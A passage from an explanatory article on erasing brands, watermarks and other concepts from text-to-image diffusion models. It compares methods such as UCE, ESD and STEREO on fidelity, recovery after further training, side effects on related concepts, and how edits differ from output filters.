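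The combined score hides this. It is the average of fidelity and brand removal:

U = ½ · S + ½ · (1 − B)

A model that returned a blank picture for every prompt would score 50%, because it would show no brands but have no fidelity. ESD-u on SDXL did no better, scoring exactly 50%. Untouched SDXL would score about 71% by the same formula, because its original pictures match themselves perfectly and 41.6% of them showed no recognisable target brand. That beats UCE's 66.95%, the highest score in the paper. By the same calculation, untouched Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev also outscore every fix tested on them.

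The two separate measures are more informative, and they make UCE look reasonably good. It cut brand presence on SDXL by about two fifths, from 53.7% to 32.0%. It apparently changed the pictures only slightly more than adding a short instruction not to draw the brand. Fidelity was 66% with UCE and 70% with the instruction, which removed almost no brands.

So many brands may have survived partly because the researchers erased each brand by name, while many of their prompts only hinted at it. An edit to the word "BMW" doesn't necessarily change what the model draws for "German car".

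### Gone, or only harder to reach

A model that no longer draws something on request may still be able to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish edits that steer the model away from a concept while the underlying knowledge remains from edits that make the concept unlikely whatever the input. They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. All seven looked successful with ordinary prompts, but more probing tests often brought the concept back after ESD or UCE. The methods that held up better did more damage to unrelated subjects. A classifier recognised these subjects in 75% of pictures after UCE, but in only 53% after STEREO, one of the more thorough methods.

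Knowledge left in a model after erasure matters most when people try to recover the erased content. Few people would try to recover a watermark, so the bigger risk is that marks return by accident.

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that further training can bring back erased concepts. The researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities, as a developer might do for ordinary reasons. After erasure with ESD, the erased celebrities were recognisable in 14% of the portraits meant to show them, and the further training raised this to 95%. The figure for MACE, which combines a direct edit with some training, rose from 4% to 39%. For UCE, it rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

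Erased objects also appeared when the prompt didn't ask for them. In one case, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car, a concept the researchers had erased from the model. This is very similar to an unrequested watermark, logo or signature appearing in an image, and UCE had the same problem in at least one of the tests. A developer who adapts an edited model would therefore need to check for the mark again, including on unrelated prompts.

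### Damage to related content

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on everyday objects. The model drew the things it was meant to keep about 92% of the time before the edits, and between 53% and 67% of the time afterwards. Erasing a broad category such as "vehicle" also left members of it, such as cars, in more than 80% of cases. A developer who erases "logo" therefore can't assume that this removes specific logos, such as the Nike swoosh.

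Some damage may be unavoidable. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, compared the activity inside the network for different concepts and found large overlaps between similar ones. They proved, under certain assumptions about how this activity affects the picture, that

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

Here κ is the share of the erased concept's region of activity that other concepts also use, and ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept. On the left, γ is the upper limit on the average change in activity for the other concepts, and L reflects how sharply the pictures respond to such changes. If κ is above zero, complete erasure has to disturb other concepts, and the disturbance grows with the overlap.

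The estimated κ was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. After STEREO erased castles, the model scored 32% for preserving similar concepts such as palaces, compared with 2% after it erased dogs. None of the thirteen tested methods both erased a concept thoroughly and preserved similar ones.

The tests covered only objects, so they didn't include marks such as logos. A logo that appears whenever somebody asks for a laptop presumably overlaps heavily with laptops, which would fit the poor fidelity in the UNBRANDING results. But the theorem counts any change to laptops as damage, and when removing a stray logo, some change to laptops is the intended result. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that draws the same laptop with a blank lid.

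Newer methods seem to preserve more of a model's ability to follow prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) raised the erasure rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 96.8%, while a score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only from 25.8 to 24.6. A rival method erased everything, but its score fell to 14.1. Researchers still question such results. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) adds a check of whether an edited model can rebuild the concept from a partly finished picture without help from the prompt.

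### Correcting a filter and correcting a model

Only somebody with access to the weights can make these edits. A website like Tab could add a filter but couldn't erase Ultraman from another company's model. Editing has an advantage over filtering when a developer releases its model, because users may be able to turn a filter off, as they easily could with the filter for explicit images that came with the first Stable Diffusion. But an edit doesn't change copies of the original model that people already have.

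The number of marks is a bigger obstacle. UNBRANDING trained a separate model for each brand, so it didn't show that all twelve could be removed from one model. A commercial service would have to remove thousands, and UCE's results at 500 artists are discouraging.

The usual argument for filters, that a provider can correct one in hours while correcting a model takes far longer, applies much more to retraining than to editing. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replaced the layer between the text encoder and the image network with one that splits the prompt's meaning into separate features. To remove a concept, they redirect the features that its name activates, so that the name has the same effect as an empty prompt. Preparing the new layer took about 10 minutes for the smallest model and 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and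 each removal then took about a second or less. The method stayed fairly stable when they removed ten styles one after another, whereas UCE got much worse.

Testing an edit to the model takes longer than testing a filter. If a filter starts to block harmless pictures of red soda cans, the provider can rerun it on stored pictures, find the mistake and loosen the rule. An edit can damage subjects that nobody thought to check, so the provider has to generate and inspect new pictures of a wide range of things. If it later finds that the model can no longer draw soda cans, it can go back to the old weights, but that also brings back the Coca-Cola logo. It can't recall an edited model that people have downloaded.

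Filters also make it easier to allow exceptions for licensed customers, but watermarks need no exceptions. Name-based edits work least well on watermarks, and Kumar and colleagues' method also starts from a name. For a mark that no prompt mentions, there is still better evidence for cleaner training data, as in SDXL, than for any of these edits.
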